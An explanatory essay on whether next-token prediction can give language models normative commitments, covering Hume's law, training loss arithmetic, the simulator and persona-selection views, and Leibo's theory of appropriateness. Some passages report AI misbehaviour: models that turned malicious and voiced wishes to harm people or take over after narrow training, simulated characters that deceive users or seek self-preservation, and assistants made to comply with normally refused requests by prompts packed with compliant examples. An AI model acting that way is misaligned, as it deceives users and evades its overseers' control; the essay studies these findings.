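# The is–ought gap and whether a purely predictive training objective can yield normative commitments

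## Hume's law, next-token prediction and what it is to hold a norm

The is–ought gap is the difference between saying how things are and saying how they ought to be. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether facts alone can justify a conclusion about what anyone should do. The question now also arises in debates about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn mostly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Much of that text concerns queues. People complain online about strangers who push in, travel guides explain where to stand at a bus stop, and novelists show that a character is selfish by having him jump the line. A model trained on millions of such remarks could tell a user who goes next at a bakery counter and what the others will mutter if someone cuts in. The question is whether the model has only learned that people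 queue, or whether it also holds, in some sense, that they should.

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group treats as binding, such as queueing, so that breaking it counts as a mistake or a wrong. Whether a model could hold a norm just from predicting text depends partly on what Hume claimed, partly on how the training works, and to a surprising extent on what "hold" means.

### Hume's passage

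David Hume ended the opening section of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by remarking on how other writers argue about morals. They start by proving that God exists, or by making observations about human affairs, in sentences that use "is" and "is not". Then, without warning, Hume finds "no proposition that is not connected with an ought, or an ought not". He wrote that this "ought" expresses a new relation, so an author who uses it must explain how it could follow from sentences of an entirely different sort.

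Later philosophers, including R. M. Hare, gave the name "Hume's law" to the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows logically from premises that only describe what is. It is doubtful that Hume meant that much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some scholars read him as saying only that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning, without any feeling of approval or disapproval. On that reading, a person who already has moral ideas may infer moral conclusions from facts. Philosophers still dispute how robust the logical thesis is.

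A report of a moral belief is an "is" statement, though it is easy to mistake for an "ought". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts "Many people find deception to be unethical", which is a report about people, with "Lying is unethical", which is a moral judgement. Similarly, "Most people at this stop believe that one should queue" contains the word "should" but is still a report, true or false depending on what those people believe. By Hume's law, even a million such reports do not entail that one should queue. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that one ought to do what the people around one expect, which is itself an "ought".

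Hume also made a claim about motivation that often accompanies his law. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", he wrote a few pages earlier. Millican, in *Hume*, gives the commonsense version that knowing what is the case cannot move us unless we care about those facts. A man may know whose turn it is and be indifferent to it. This claim is about what gets a creature to act, whereas Hume's law is about which sentences follow from which, so an argument about language models that establishes one does not thereby establish the other.

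### How prediction works, and how it becomes output

Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each word, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "All" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

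Now the training text supplies the word that really came next, which is "all". The loss, the measure of error, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to this word. With natural logarithms that is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the text continued with "that", the loss would have been −log 0.08, about 2.53, and a network that had given the right word a probability of 1 would have lost nothing. Over a stretch of T tokens the training program takes the average:

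L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ₊₁ is the actual next token, and p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) is the probability the network assigned to it given the preceding tokens.

Next, the program works out whether a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the average loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the example, this raises the score of "all" and lowers the other three. The program then repeats the process with more text, over many billions of tokens. At each position, the network gets the true preceding words, not its own earlier guesses. Jurafsky and Martin call the method self-supervised because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

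The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the text's frequencies, and no term in the formula measures whether a passage is true or decent. Suppose that, of a hundred passages beginning "He saw the line and went to the", seventy continue with "back" and thirty with "front". If the network gives "back" the probability q and "front" the rest, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest, about 0.61, when q is exactly 0.7. If it gave "back", the more polite continuation, a probability of 0.9, its average loss would be higher, at about 0.76.

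Human text is nevertheless full of judgements, and these affect the probabilities a model learns. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". Continuations such as "evil" or "morally wrong and unjust" are probable, while "OK" is so improbable that in practice it will not appear. These probabilities depend on context, though, and one would expect different ones if the same words appeared in the diary of a fictional murderer.

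So far the network has produced only numbers, which sampling turns into text. A program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats. Developers can make the draw more or less varied by changing the temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Sampling doesn't change the weights, but it uses the probabilities to choose what to write, whereas in training they were estimates of what somebody had written. If the text so far is a story about a bus stop, the characters will probably line up in the output.

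A language model that has had only this predictive training (pretraining) is a base model. If given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet. The assistants people use have also had post-training, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies in which someone has marked one "accepted" and the other "rejected", and trains the model to produce the accepted kind. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money; the accepted reply declines, and the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. Developers also reward outputs that pass an automatic test, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem. All of these are forms of selection,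 which means any step that keeps or strengthens an output because a person or test rates it as better.

### Four senses of having a norm

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished an observer who describes a group's rules from a member who accepts them as guides to conduct. Hart had lawyers and citizens in mind. Language models require finer categories, because a system might have only some of the characteristics of a member.

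*Representing* a norm means having accurate information about what some group requires. An anthropologist studying a bus queue has this information, and so does a pickpocket working it. *Hart's positivism*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of someone who learns that a society forbids saying "rooster" three times in the morning, but feels no guilt when doing it. Both sides of the dispute can accept that a model that predicts talk about queues well represents the norms of queuing in this sense.

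*Conforming by default* is acting as a norm requires when nothing in the situation specially calls for it, as when a commuter who is thinking about lunch drifts to the end of the line. Much human good behaviour may be like this. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the basic facts about norms that they work mainly through automatic habit and keep guiding people who are distracted. But a group can share a habit without having a rule. According to Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a study of Hart, the difference is largely that people criticise those who break a rule. If everyone in an office drinks coffee at ten and one colleague does not, no one objects, but someone who pushes in at the coffee machine gets a remark, and the others think the remark fair. When no one steps out of line, an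 onlooker could not tell the habit from the rule.

*Caring* about a norm means being motivated by it to correct one's own breaches and to follow it even when that is inconvenient. A woman who realizes she has stepped in front of an old man in a queue goes back behind him, even though he hasn't noticed. A man misses his train rather than push past eight people at the ticket window. These actions are harder to fake than lining up on a quiet day, though someone might also do them out of fear of being seen breaking the norm.

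Answering for a norm means accepting that others may hold you to it, and being able to give and respond to reasons about it. For example, a man accused of jumping a queue might apologise and move, or explain that the clerk sent him away to fill in a form and told him to come straight back. The others in the queue then decide whether to accept his explanation. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) treats this ability to appeal to standards when challenged as the mark of "norm participation". It calls the aim of AI models' training "norm conformance".

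Caring and answering usually go together in adults, and Hart's idea of acceptance has something of both, but either can occur without the other. A three-year-old may be miserable at having taken someone's turn and have no reasons to offer. A clerk may enforce the queue, quote the rule and admit his own slips, but do it only for the wages. Shapiro points out that on Hart's account judges may likewise accept the law only for their pay. "Normative commitment" means holding a norm in either of these two demanding senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

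### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a way to distinguish knowing about queues from wanting to keep to one. She imagined a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. If the detective's list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, whereas the shopper puts something back or fetches what he forgot. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, and desires are supposed to make the world match them. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, dispute that this can explain what beliefs and desires are, but it is still useful for asking what gets changed when things do not match.

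During pretraining, the network is clearly in the position of the detective who records what the shopper buys, because the text stays fixed and the weights change to fit it. Sampling is less clear, because each word the program draws becomes part of the text, much as the shopper's choices fill the basket. But the shopper also checks his basket against the list and corrects mistakes, whereas no step in sampling compares the text with a standard it was meant to meet. Corrections could still appear in the output, because people's writing contains many apologies and second thoughts, a good predictor will reproduce them where they are likely, and each sampled word becomes context for the words after it. People who agree on every detail of the mechanism can still disagree about whether a model that writes "sorry, you were before me" in the right place is correcting a breach or only continuing a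 text in which someone does.

### Holding a norm and being right

The word "normative" covers two separate questions, whether a person or system holds a norm and whether that norm is correct. In a town where servants must wait until every householder has been served, a servant may believe in the rule, scold others for breaking it and step back when he catches himself breaking it. He firmly holds the norm, even though it is a bad one. Holding a bad norm need not involve a mistake, either. Hart, as Shapiro quotes him, allowed that people may accept rules while realising, more or less vividly, "that the rules are morally objectionable". Conversely, a machine that hands out numbered tickets can ensure that everyone is served in a fair order without holding any norm.

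Hume's law applies most directly to whether a norm is correct. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that records of human behaviour show what people chose, and that no quantity of them settles what people ought to have chosen. It extends the point to training on human preferences, which also relies on records of what people picked, so by this argument post-training can no more show that a norm is right than pretraining can. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether a model could hold a norm, correct or not, the way people hold norms they never derived from anything.

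The dispute over predictive training is mainly about what it means to hold a norm, and there are four views. The first is that prediction yields only descriptions of what people value, and that any norms a model holds must come from later selection. Leibo and colleagues give the fullest version of the opposing view, that people follow norms by predicting what a person like themselves does in a situation like the present one, so learned prediction is already how norms work in humans. *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay on the prospects for aligning AI, argues that seeing what others do gives a creature an "ought" only if it has social drives, which are built-in motives to care about approval, belonging or other people's welfare for their own sake. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* takes the fourth view, that to hold a norm is to be answerable to others for it.

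## The view that prediction only describes and later selection supplies the norms

People who hold that prediction yields only descriptions agree that a base model represents many norms, but deny that it holds any. They say that if a company later builds an assistant from the model and it refuses to help with a fraud, it refuses because someone at the company preferred replies that refuse. Their argument starts with how the training loss is calculated.

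### The loss and the lost wallet

In the queue example, the average loss was lowest, at about 0.61, when the model's probabilities matched the 70:30 split in the text. A more extreme case shows how much the loss rises when a model is more honest than its corpus, the body of text it learns from. Suppose that after the words "he found the wallet and", 70% of texts have him return it and 30% have him keep it. The split is the same, so the lowest possible expected loss is again 0.611 nats, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that gives 0.99 to returning the wallet and 0.01 to keeping it has an expected loss of

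−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.389 nats

Nearly all of this loss comes from the 30% of texts in which the man keeps the wallet. The loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61 nats, on each of those texts and about 0.01 on each of the others. The training program therefore lowers the score for "returned". On average it moves that score in proportion to the frequency minus the model's probability, here 0.70 − 0.99 = −0.29, and it stops only when the two are equal. After training on this corpus, the model would write about finders acting honestly less often than it did before.

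The loss would also rise if the model were less honest than its corpus. If the model gave even odds that the man returns the wallet, the loss would be 0.693 nats, and training would push the probability of returning it up to 0.7. So the objective isn't biased towards dishonesty. If the man had returned the wallet in 95% of the texts, the best predictor would have looked scrupulous, and the people who wrote the texts would have deserved the credit.

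Suppose the developers try to fix this by adding to the corpus ten thousand sermons and police leaflets stating that anyone who finds a wallet must hand it in. The model gets better at predicting sermons and leaflets, and "you must hand it in" becomes a likely continuation wherever a priest or a police officer is speaking. The new texts might also slightly change how the model continues stories about found wallets, but ten thousand texts saying that finders may keep what they find could reverse that change.

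*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar point in proposing a different kind of predictor. Philosophers dispute whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" can be. Ordinary pretraining doesn't label sentences with "Agent A said", but the effect on the loss is much the same, because "must" counts only as a word that somebody wrote after certain other words. Adding more examples of "must" to the training data adds facts about who says it and where.

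### One predictor, many characters

The 70% figure is an average over different kinds of text, and a good predictor can do better than predicting 70% for all of them. Suppose half of the wallet texts come from parish newsletters, where 95% of finders return the wallet, and half from crime novels, where 45% do. A model that cannot tell the two apart can achieve an expected loss no lower than 0.611 nats. A model that can tell them apart can achieve about 0.199 on the newsletters and 0.688 on the novels, an average of 0.443. Training thus favours a model that can work out from the opening lines what sort of person is writing, or being written about, and continue accordingly, which makes it better at predicting both honest and dishonest people.

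In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, built a general account of language models on this fact. The essay, *Simulators*, distinguishes the trained network (the "simulator") from the characters and events in the text it produces (the "simulacra"). Janus compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the failure is still the student's. Similarly, if a character in a model's output plans a robbery, the plan belongs to the character, and the network would just as readily produce a detective who foils it.

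Janus thinks there is no evidence that the network is an agent with the goal of predicting well. Such an agent would have reasons to steer conversations towards dull, predictable text and to avoid being switched off. But during pretraining nobody samples the network's output and scores what happens next, so training favours only weights that fit existing text, not weights that make later text easier to predict.

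Janus draws from this the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, pursuing it with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The name comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus's version adds only that such agents are in principle predictable. If it is right, we cannot tell from a falling loss which norms the next character will follow. A very good predictor can write an incompetent swindler as well as a brilliant one, and has to if the text calls for it.

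The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because it covers only what a model *can* simulate, not how often it will do so. A model trained on text with few saints will rarely produce one unprompted, and its default output may heavily favour some norms over others. Janus also makes the picture conditional on the network having become what the loss favours, which loss figures alone cannot guarantee. *Simulators* places goals in the characters, and a character who walks across town to return a wallet cares, within the story, about the norm of returning lost property. Concluding that there is no commitment anywhere therefore requires the further premise that a character's caring does not count as anyone's, which the essay's distinction doesn't establish.

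### A predictor designed to have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not rush to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, a predictor without goals. One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. People could then use the system as a guardrail for other AIs. When another AI proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a program would block the action if the chance was too high. The proposal requires a predictor without goals because people could not rely on its estimates if it had a stake in the outcome.

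The 2025 paper defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, when the situation itself gives no reason to. An ordinary classifier, which sorts items into categories and learns from the same kind of loss as a language model, has no such preference. It gains one if its designers count errors on one category double. In the wallet example, a trainer who counted every returned wallet twice would move the best probability from 0.70 to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82. The extra 0.12 reflects a preference the trainer introduced. Bengio and colleagues come very close to the view discussed in this section when they say that, by this standard, a language model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. It typically acquires goals afterwards, from instruction tuning and from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains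 the model on people's ratings of its replies.

The same paper also notes that people are agents, so a model that learns to imitate them learns to imitate agents, and a prompt may call up a character who wants to preserve itself or deceives the user to get its way. This is compatible with the claim that the network prefers nothing. A network without preferences can still write text directed at a goal, and if a program acts on that text, the effects will be those of pursuing the goal. So a model that "only describes" is not necessarily harmless or inert.

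The 2026 paper responds by changing both the data and the rules of training. A preparatory step would turn most text into records of the form "source S asserted X" and reserve plain factual wording for measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. When asked whether X is true, the system should then estimate whether it is, not what people would write about it. No training step may favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happens when people use it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way "disinterested".

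Their safety argument is that a catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions. Such predictors should be very rare among all those that fit the data equally well, and training gives no signal that leads towards them. A theorem puts this as a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, counted before training, and C is the greatest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C no more than a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper proves the inequality under stated assumptions, but offers only plausibility arguments that R and C are small. It also sets requirements for the preparatory step without giving a finished method. No existing base model meets these conditions.

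Bengio and colleagues say that their system, like human scientists, has no guarantee of finding moral truth, even if it exists. A Scientist AI could report who condemns keeping a lost wallet and predict what they will do about it, which is what someone who thinks prediction only describes would expect.

### How post-training picks a character

A base model can produce both good and bad characters, but commercial assistants mostly resemble the good ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that they and others at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have found useful. They credit earlier writers, including janus, with the general idea. Pretraining teaches the network to write many characters, or personas. Post-training then works like evidence about one character, the Assistant, whose lines the network has to write in conversations with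 users. Each training example shows how the Assistant replies to a request. Hypotheses about its character that predicted the reply gain weight, and the others lose it.

A small calculation shows how quickly this could work. Suppose the Assistant is equally likely to be honest or a swindler. Asked what to do with a found wallet, an honest assistant would advise handing it in 95% of the time, and a swindler would do so 45% of the time to appear honest. Each training example in which the reply is to hand it in multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1, so ten examples bring them to more than 1,700 to 1. Real post-training is less simple, and Marks and colleagues consider the claim that it only reweights hypotheses in this way somewhat too strong for the evidence.

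Part of their case comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Models trained to slip security flaws into code without telling the user also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. These results make sense if training changes the network's estimate of who the Assistant is, because planting flaws in secret suggests bad character in a way that planting them on request does not. There is reason for a little caution, since this explanation came after the result. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the same theory might have been used to predict that nothing much would happen, though the contrast between the two kinds of prompt is harder to dismiss.

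In another experiment, Marks and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training. They wrote a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will solve a probability problem about dice, and if it lands tails, the assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, which changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the model consistently gave more probability to the outcome that led to a task it preferred. The pretrained model from which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 typically gave probabilities near 50%.

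For a fair coin, even odds have an expected loss of 0.69 nats. The post-trained model's odds in the poisoning example, once the two probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, have an expected loss of about 2.25 nats. Post-training had moved the model away from the best prediction and towards the preferred outcome, much as with the model that gave 0.99 to returning the wallet. This is an unusually clear illustration of the view that preferences arrive with selection. But the experiment measures a shift in probabilities, which falls short of caring about a norm.

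The coin-flip result is also slightly hard to explain with the persona selection model, because the user flips the coin and the Assistant's preferences should make no difference to how it lands. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They consider one view in which the network is a neutral engine and every goal belongs to a character, and another in which the network is itself an alien agent playing the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which might serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged. If something like that exists, post-training does more than select among existing characters.

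If the persona selection model is broadly right, however, "selection supplies the norms" needs rewording, because the honest character's habits, scruples and turns of phrase come from pretraining. Researchers who examined a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training found an internal feature that largely controlled the change and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. On this view, the characters were already there, and post-training chose which one the model would adopt. It thus supplied an ordering among norms whose content the model had learned by prediction. A stronger claim would require showing that selection adds a motive none of the characters had. Whether reward-based training does this is a question for a later section.

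### A corpus that people have already selected

People filter what they write by moral standards, so the corpus is not the neutral record of behavior that the argument has so far assumed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that authors usually write what their readers will find morally acceptable, and that public documents mostly condemn crimes and propose constructive things to do. A network that predicts such text therefore learns facts and values together from the same sentences, rather than learning the facts first and receiving the values later. The paper concludes that language models will by default give ethical answers.

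The wallet arithmetic strengthens this objection. Suppose that about 54% of finders return a wallet, and that people write about returned wallets twice as often as about kept ones. Returned wallets will then make up 70% of the cases in the corpus, and a predictor trained with an unweighted loss will assign a return a probability of 0.70. A predictor trained on a complete record of real cases, with each return counted twice, would assign the same probability. Bengio and colleagues say that double weighting gives a classifier a preference. If so, it seems arbitrary to deny that writers can do the same by choosing what to publish, since both procedures lead to the same probabilities.

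Anyone who holds the selection view should give up the word "later", because some of the selection that shapes a model's output took place before training began, when someone decided that a story was worth telling or an editor cut a paragraph. Developers can add to this selection when they choose the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Tice and others in which raising the share of descriptions of well-behaved AI systems in that text made the finished assistant behave better, while more descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

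Defenders of this view can still claim that the loss itself contributes none of this. It passes on whatever weighting the corpus's writers applied, and would do the same for a corpus of propaganda. That weighting is also less wholesome than *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests. The paper considers it highly unlikely that the texts would include plans to murder, steal or embezzle, but crime novels and court reports are full of them. Writers select for what people are willing to read, which has always included stories about swindlers.

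The paper also claims little about commitment. It defines values as systematic preferences, a standard that a model might meet by continuing sentences one way much more often than another. In the terms used here, that is closer to conforming by default than to caring. The paper says that language models have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values", because their preferences don't come from a drive to keep a living body going. So the objection shows that prediction can pass on a moral slant, but leaves open whether the model is committed to anything.

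### Selecting with a prompt

The other difficulty is that a prompt can select a character without any further training. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic made a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant behaves helpfully, before the user's question, so that a helpful reply was the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues stress that such a system is still a predictive model, conditioned on a particular opening. In the wallet example, the heading "From the parish newsletter" raises the probability of an honest finder from 0.70 to 0.95 without changing the weights or the loss.

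Labels in the corpus can do the same thing more systematically. If developers mark every passage as honest or dishonest before pretraining, the loss function stays the same, and the network also uses the labels to predict what comes next. A prompt that begins with the honest label will then produce mostly honest characters, although the network has learned the dishonest ones just as thoroughly.

Even a plain description of what a character does may be enough to make a model do it when playing that character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Replying in German is only a habit, but researchers could try the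 same procedure with the statement that an assistant always admits its mistakes.

Defenders of the view must therefore concede that selection needs neither a new objective nor any change to the weights. They can reply that a person still did the selecting, by writing the prompt or assigning the labels they thought would lead to better outputs, and that the loss had no part in that decision. This is true, but the view now claims rather little. If authors, editors, labellers and prompt writers all count as selectors, the view rules out only a model whose good conduct does not depend on anyone's judgement, and nobody has proposed such a model.

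A more substantial claim would be that post-training fixes a character more firmly than a prompt does. A character set by a prompt may last only until the next prompt, and a user can replace the parish newsletter with a thieves' handbook in a few seconds. The coin-flip experiment offers some support for the claim, since the preferences from post-training appeared even in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. But the difference may be one of degree. Post-trained assistants have complied with requests they would normally refuse when users filled the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies with everything. On the persona selection model, those examples are very strong evidence about who the Assistant is, and enough of them can outweigh post-training.

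## The view that human norm-following is itself learned prediction

The selection view assumes that people hold norms in some way that prediction alone could not provide. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes that people follow norms by predicting what someone like themselves would do, and then doing it. The paper calls this predictive pattern completion, and it closely resembles the way a language model continues a text. Their 2026 paper restates the theory and contrasts it with the economists' view that people maximise some reward. If the theory is right, the fact that a language model only predicts does not rule out its having normative commitments, because people who queue and return wallets are only predicting too.

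### How a prediction becomes an act

Leibo and colleagues suppose that every adult brain contains something like a trained language model, which they identify with the neocortex, and a separate store of memories, which they identify with the hippocampus. In their example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table in front of her. That observation, put into words, is the start of a text. Her memory then supplies the entries most relevant to it: she is hungry, and she likes to eat apples. Finally comes a question, "What does Alice do next?", and the network continues the text. The likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, so she eats it, and the whole episode goes into her memory. In symbols,

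a ~ p(· | o, z₁, …, z_K)

Here o is the observation, the z's are the memories and other thoughts that come after it, p is the network, and ~ means that the action a is a random draw from the network's probabilities. A language model samples its output in the same way, except that here a body carries out the sentence. Leibo and colleagues compare Alice to an actor playing the part of Alice, who predicts what Alice would do and then does it.

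The example then changes what she remembers. If her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to eat the apple, and this memory will come up whenever there are apples around, whereas Bob's request concerned only one. If there is a plate on the table instead of the banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network's weights already contain that. She might also ask herself how long it is until her next meal. If there is a feast in an hour, she is more likely to eat nothing.

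Bob's request changes the text that Alice's network has to continue, and people who remember such a request mostly leave the apple alone. Alice never weighs the pleasure of the apple against Bob's annoyance. Her memories shape her network's prediction just as the heading "From the parish newsletter" shaped the model's prediction in the wallet example, although no developer chose her memories.

In social life the important questions are "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A man who reaches a bus stop in an unfamiliar town may answer that this is a queue, that he is a polite visitor, and that polite visitors go to the back. Leibo and colleagues use these questions to describe how the brain might organise information, not to claim that people literally talk to themselves this way. People learn which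 questions to ask just as they learn everything else. On this theory, economists and managers even learn the habit of listing their options and choosing the one with the best expected result from their peers, who think badly of anyone who decides differently.

A rule that people have just heard is stored in memory and affects them only when it comes to mind. With repetition, it is encoded in the weights, and they follow it without thinking. They may not be able to state it, just as most people could not say exactly how far they stand from someone they are talking to. Leibo and colleagues call rules that people can state explicit norms and the others implicit norms, and think that implicit norms usually prevail when the two conflict. They think this happens for the same reason that changing a language model's weights produces a behaviour more robustly than prompting for it. If they are right,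 post-training is more like upbringing than like giving an instruction.

### Approval and disapproval as information

The theory's definition of a norm has two parts, precedent and sanction. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues give a test for this that imagines changing someone's memories. For example, a commuter might remember a hundred people getting on the bus at the front. He is sensitive to convention if replacing some of those memories with people getting on at the back would make him more likely to use the back door, and replacing more of them would increase the effect. A convention may be narrow, like one family's way of celebrating birthdays, or generic, meaning that it holds among many people who are mostly strangers.

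For Leibo and colleagues, a sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, and it works by adding text to the memory of whoever hears it. Most theories treat sanctions differently. In reinforcement learning, for example, a punishment is a number that lowers the learner's score, and the learner changes its behaviour to raise the score again. In Leibo and colleagues' account, a girl who hears her father mutter "disgusting" at a man pushing into a queue remembers the remark, and at the next queue her network has to continue a text that includes it. The remark may affect her more than it affects the man, who perhaps didn't hear it. They give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. This does nothing to the prime minister, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave and may vote accordingly.

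According to the theory, people learn even the difference between approval and disapproval. An offensive hand gesture, for example, offends only those who know what it means. Leibo and colleagues allow that some sanctions, such as excluding someone from the group, may be nearly universal. That fits a little awkwardly with the claim that the meaning of sanctions is conventional, since one would expect conventions to vary more.

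By this definition, behaviour is normative when a generic convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The office's coffee at ten is therefore only a convention, while taking turns at the machine is a norm. The definition specifies when a group has a norm, but not whether the norm is right. The rule that servants must wait until every householder has been served would satisfy it if people regularly scolded the servants who broke it.

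The formal version of the definition is too broad, because it counts as a sanction any information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely. If Bob tells Alice that there is a worm in the apple, she will switch to the banana, but Bob has not disapproved of anything. The definition therefore needs to require disapproval specifically, and the theory needs to explain why disapproval would deter Alice if it isn't unpleasant to her. Presumably it deters her because people mostly stop doing what others disapprove of, and her network has learned this pattern like any other.

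### Five facts and the evidence

Leibo and colleagues want to explain five general facts about norms. First, norms depend on context, so people shout outdoors but whisper in a cinema, as one would expect if everything a person notices, including their own role, becomes part of the text their network continues. Second, norms are largely arbitrary, like wearing black at funerals, because precedent can sustain almost any practice once it has started. Third, people follow norms automatically in familiar situations, which call for only a short and very likely continuation, while unfamiliar situations need a long chain of thought that a distraction can interrupt. Fourth, norms can change fast, as with smoking in public, because everyone who changes sides adds to the precedents for the new behaviour. Fifth, people maintain norms by sanctioning, but Leibo and colleagues built sanctioning into their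 definition of a norm, so the theory deserves less credit for explaining it.

Leibo and colleagues argue, against the economists, that pattern completion does all this with fewer assumptions. A theory of rational choice needs a mechanism that maximises something and a utility function, a table of how much each outcome is worth to the person, which the theorist has to supply from outside the theory. Pattern completion needs only a network that predicts. They accept that incentives affect people. On their account, a manager whose thoughts include the sentence "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits" will do profitable things, because that is how such a text continues. They also think that tastes are not fixed in advance. Someone who thinks of himself as a lover of rock music has inferred it from his past and the company he keeps.

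It is less clear that their theory is simpler. The theorist no longer has to specify what people want, but now needs a network with an enormous number of weights, trained on text written by millions of people who themselves had wants. Almost any behaviour is a likely continuation of *some* text, so the theory could explain nearly anything if the theorist were free to guess a person's memories after seeing the behaviour. To test the theory, the theorist would have to fix the network and the memories before observing what the person does.

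Some of the evidence Leibo and colleagues cite comes from neuroscience. In one study, a language model could predict most of the explainable variation in activity in the brain's language network as people understood sentences. In another, researchers recorded directly from the brains of people listening to a podcast and found that they predicted each next word and registered surprise when the prediction was wrong. These studies are good evidence that people predict what others will say, but they do not show that people choose their own actions in the same way, which is the part of the theory that matters for norms.

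In a study that Leibo and colleagues cite, expert bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt for most of their meat, did not know some of the trade-offs in a bow's design. Most participants justified their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". They were evidently following a tradition rather than calculating from the physics of bows. But someone can follow a tradition because he wants meat, so the study helps explain how the Hadza know what to do and does little to explain why they do it.

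Leibo and colleagues also hold that changing a convention takes a critical mass of people who act together and so create new precedents. They cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which reported that groups of language models formed conventions among themselves. This finding fits a theory in which predictors pick up precedents from each other. However, a convention is only half of a norm as Leibo and colleagues define it. A group of models that has settled on a common word for something has a convention, but whether it also has a norm depends on what happens to a model that uses a different word.

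### Starting with an adult

Leibo and colleagues begin their theory with Alice, an adult who already knows the language and customs of her culture. They say this lets them remain agnostic about the roles of nature and nurture in producing such a person. They accept that the approach explains less about where culture first came from or how individuals develop before they acquire it.

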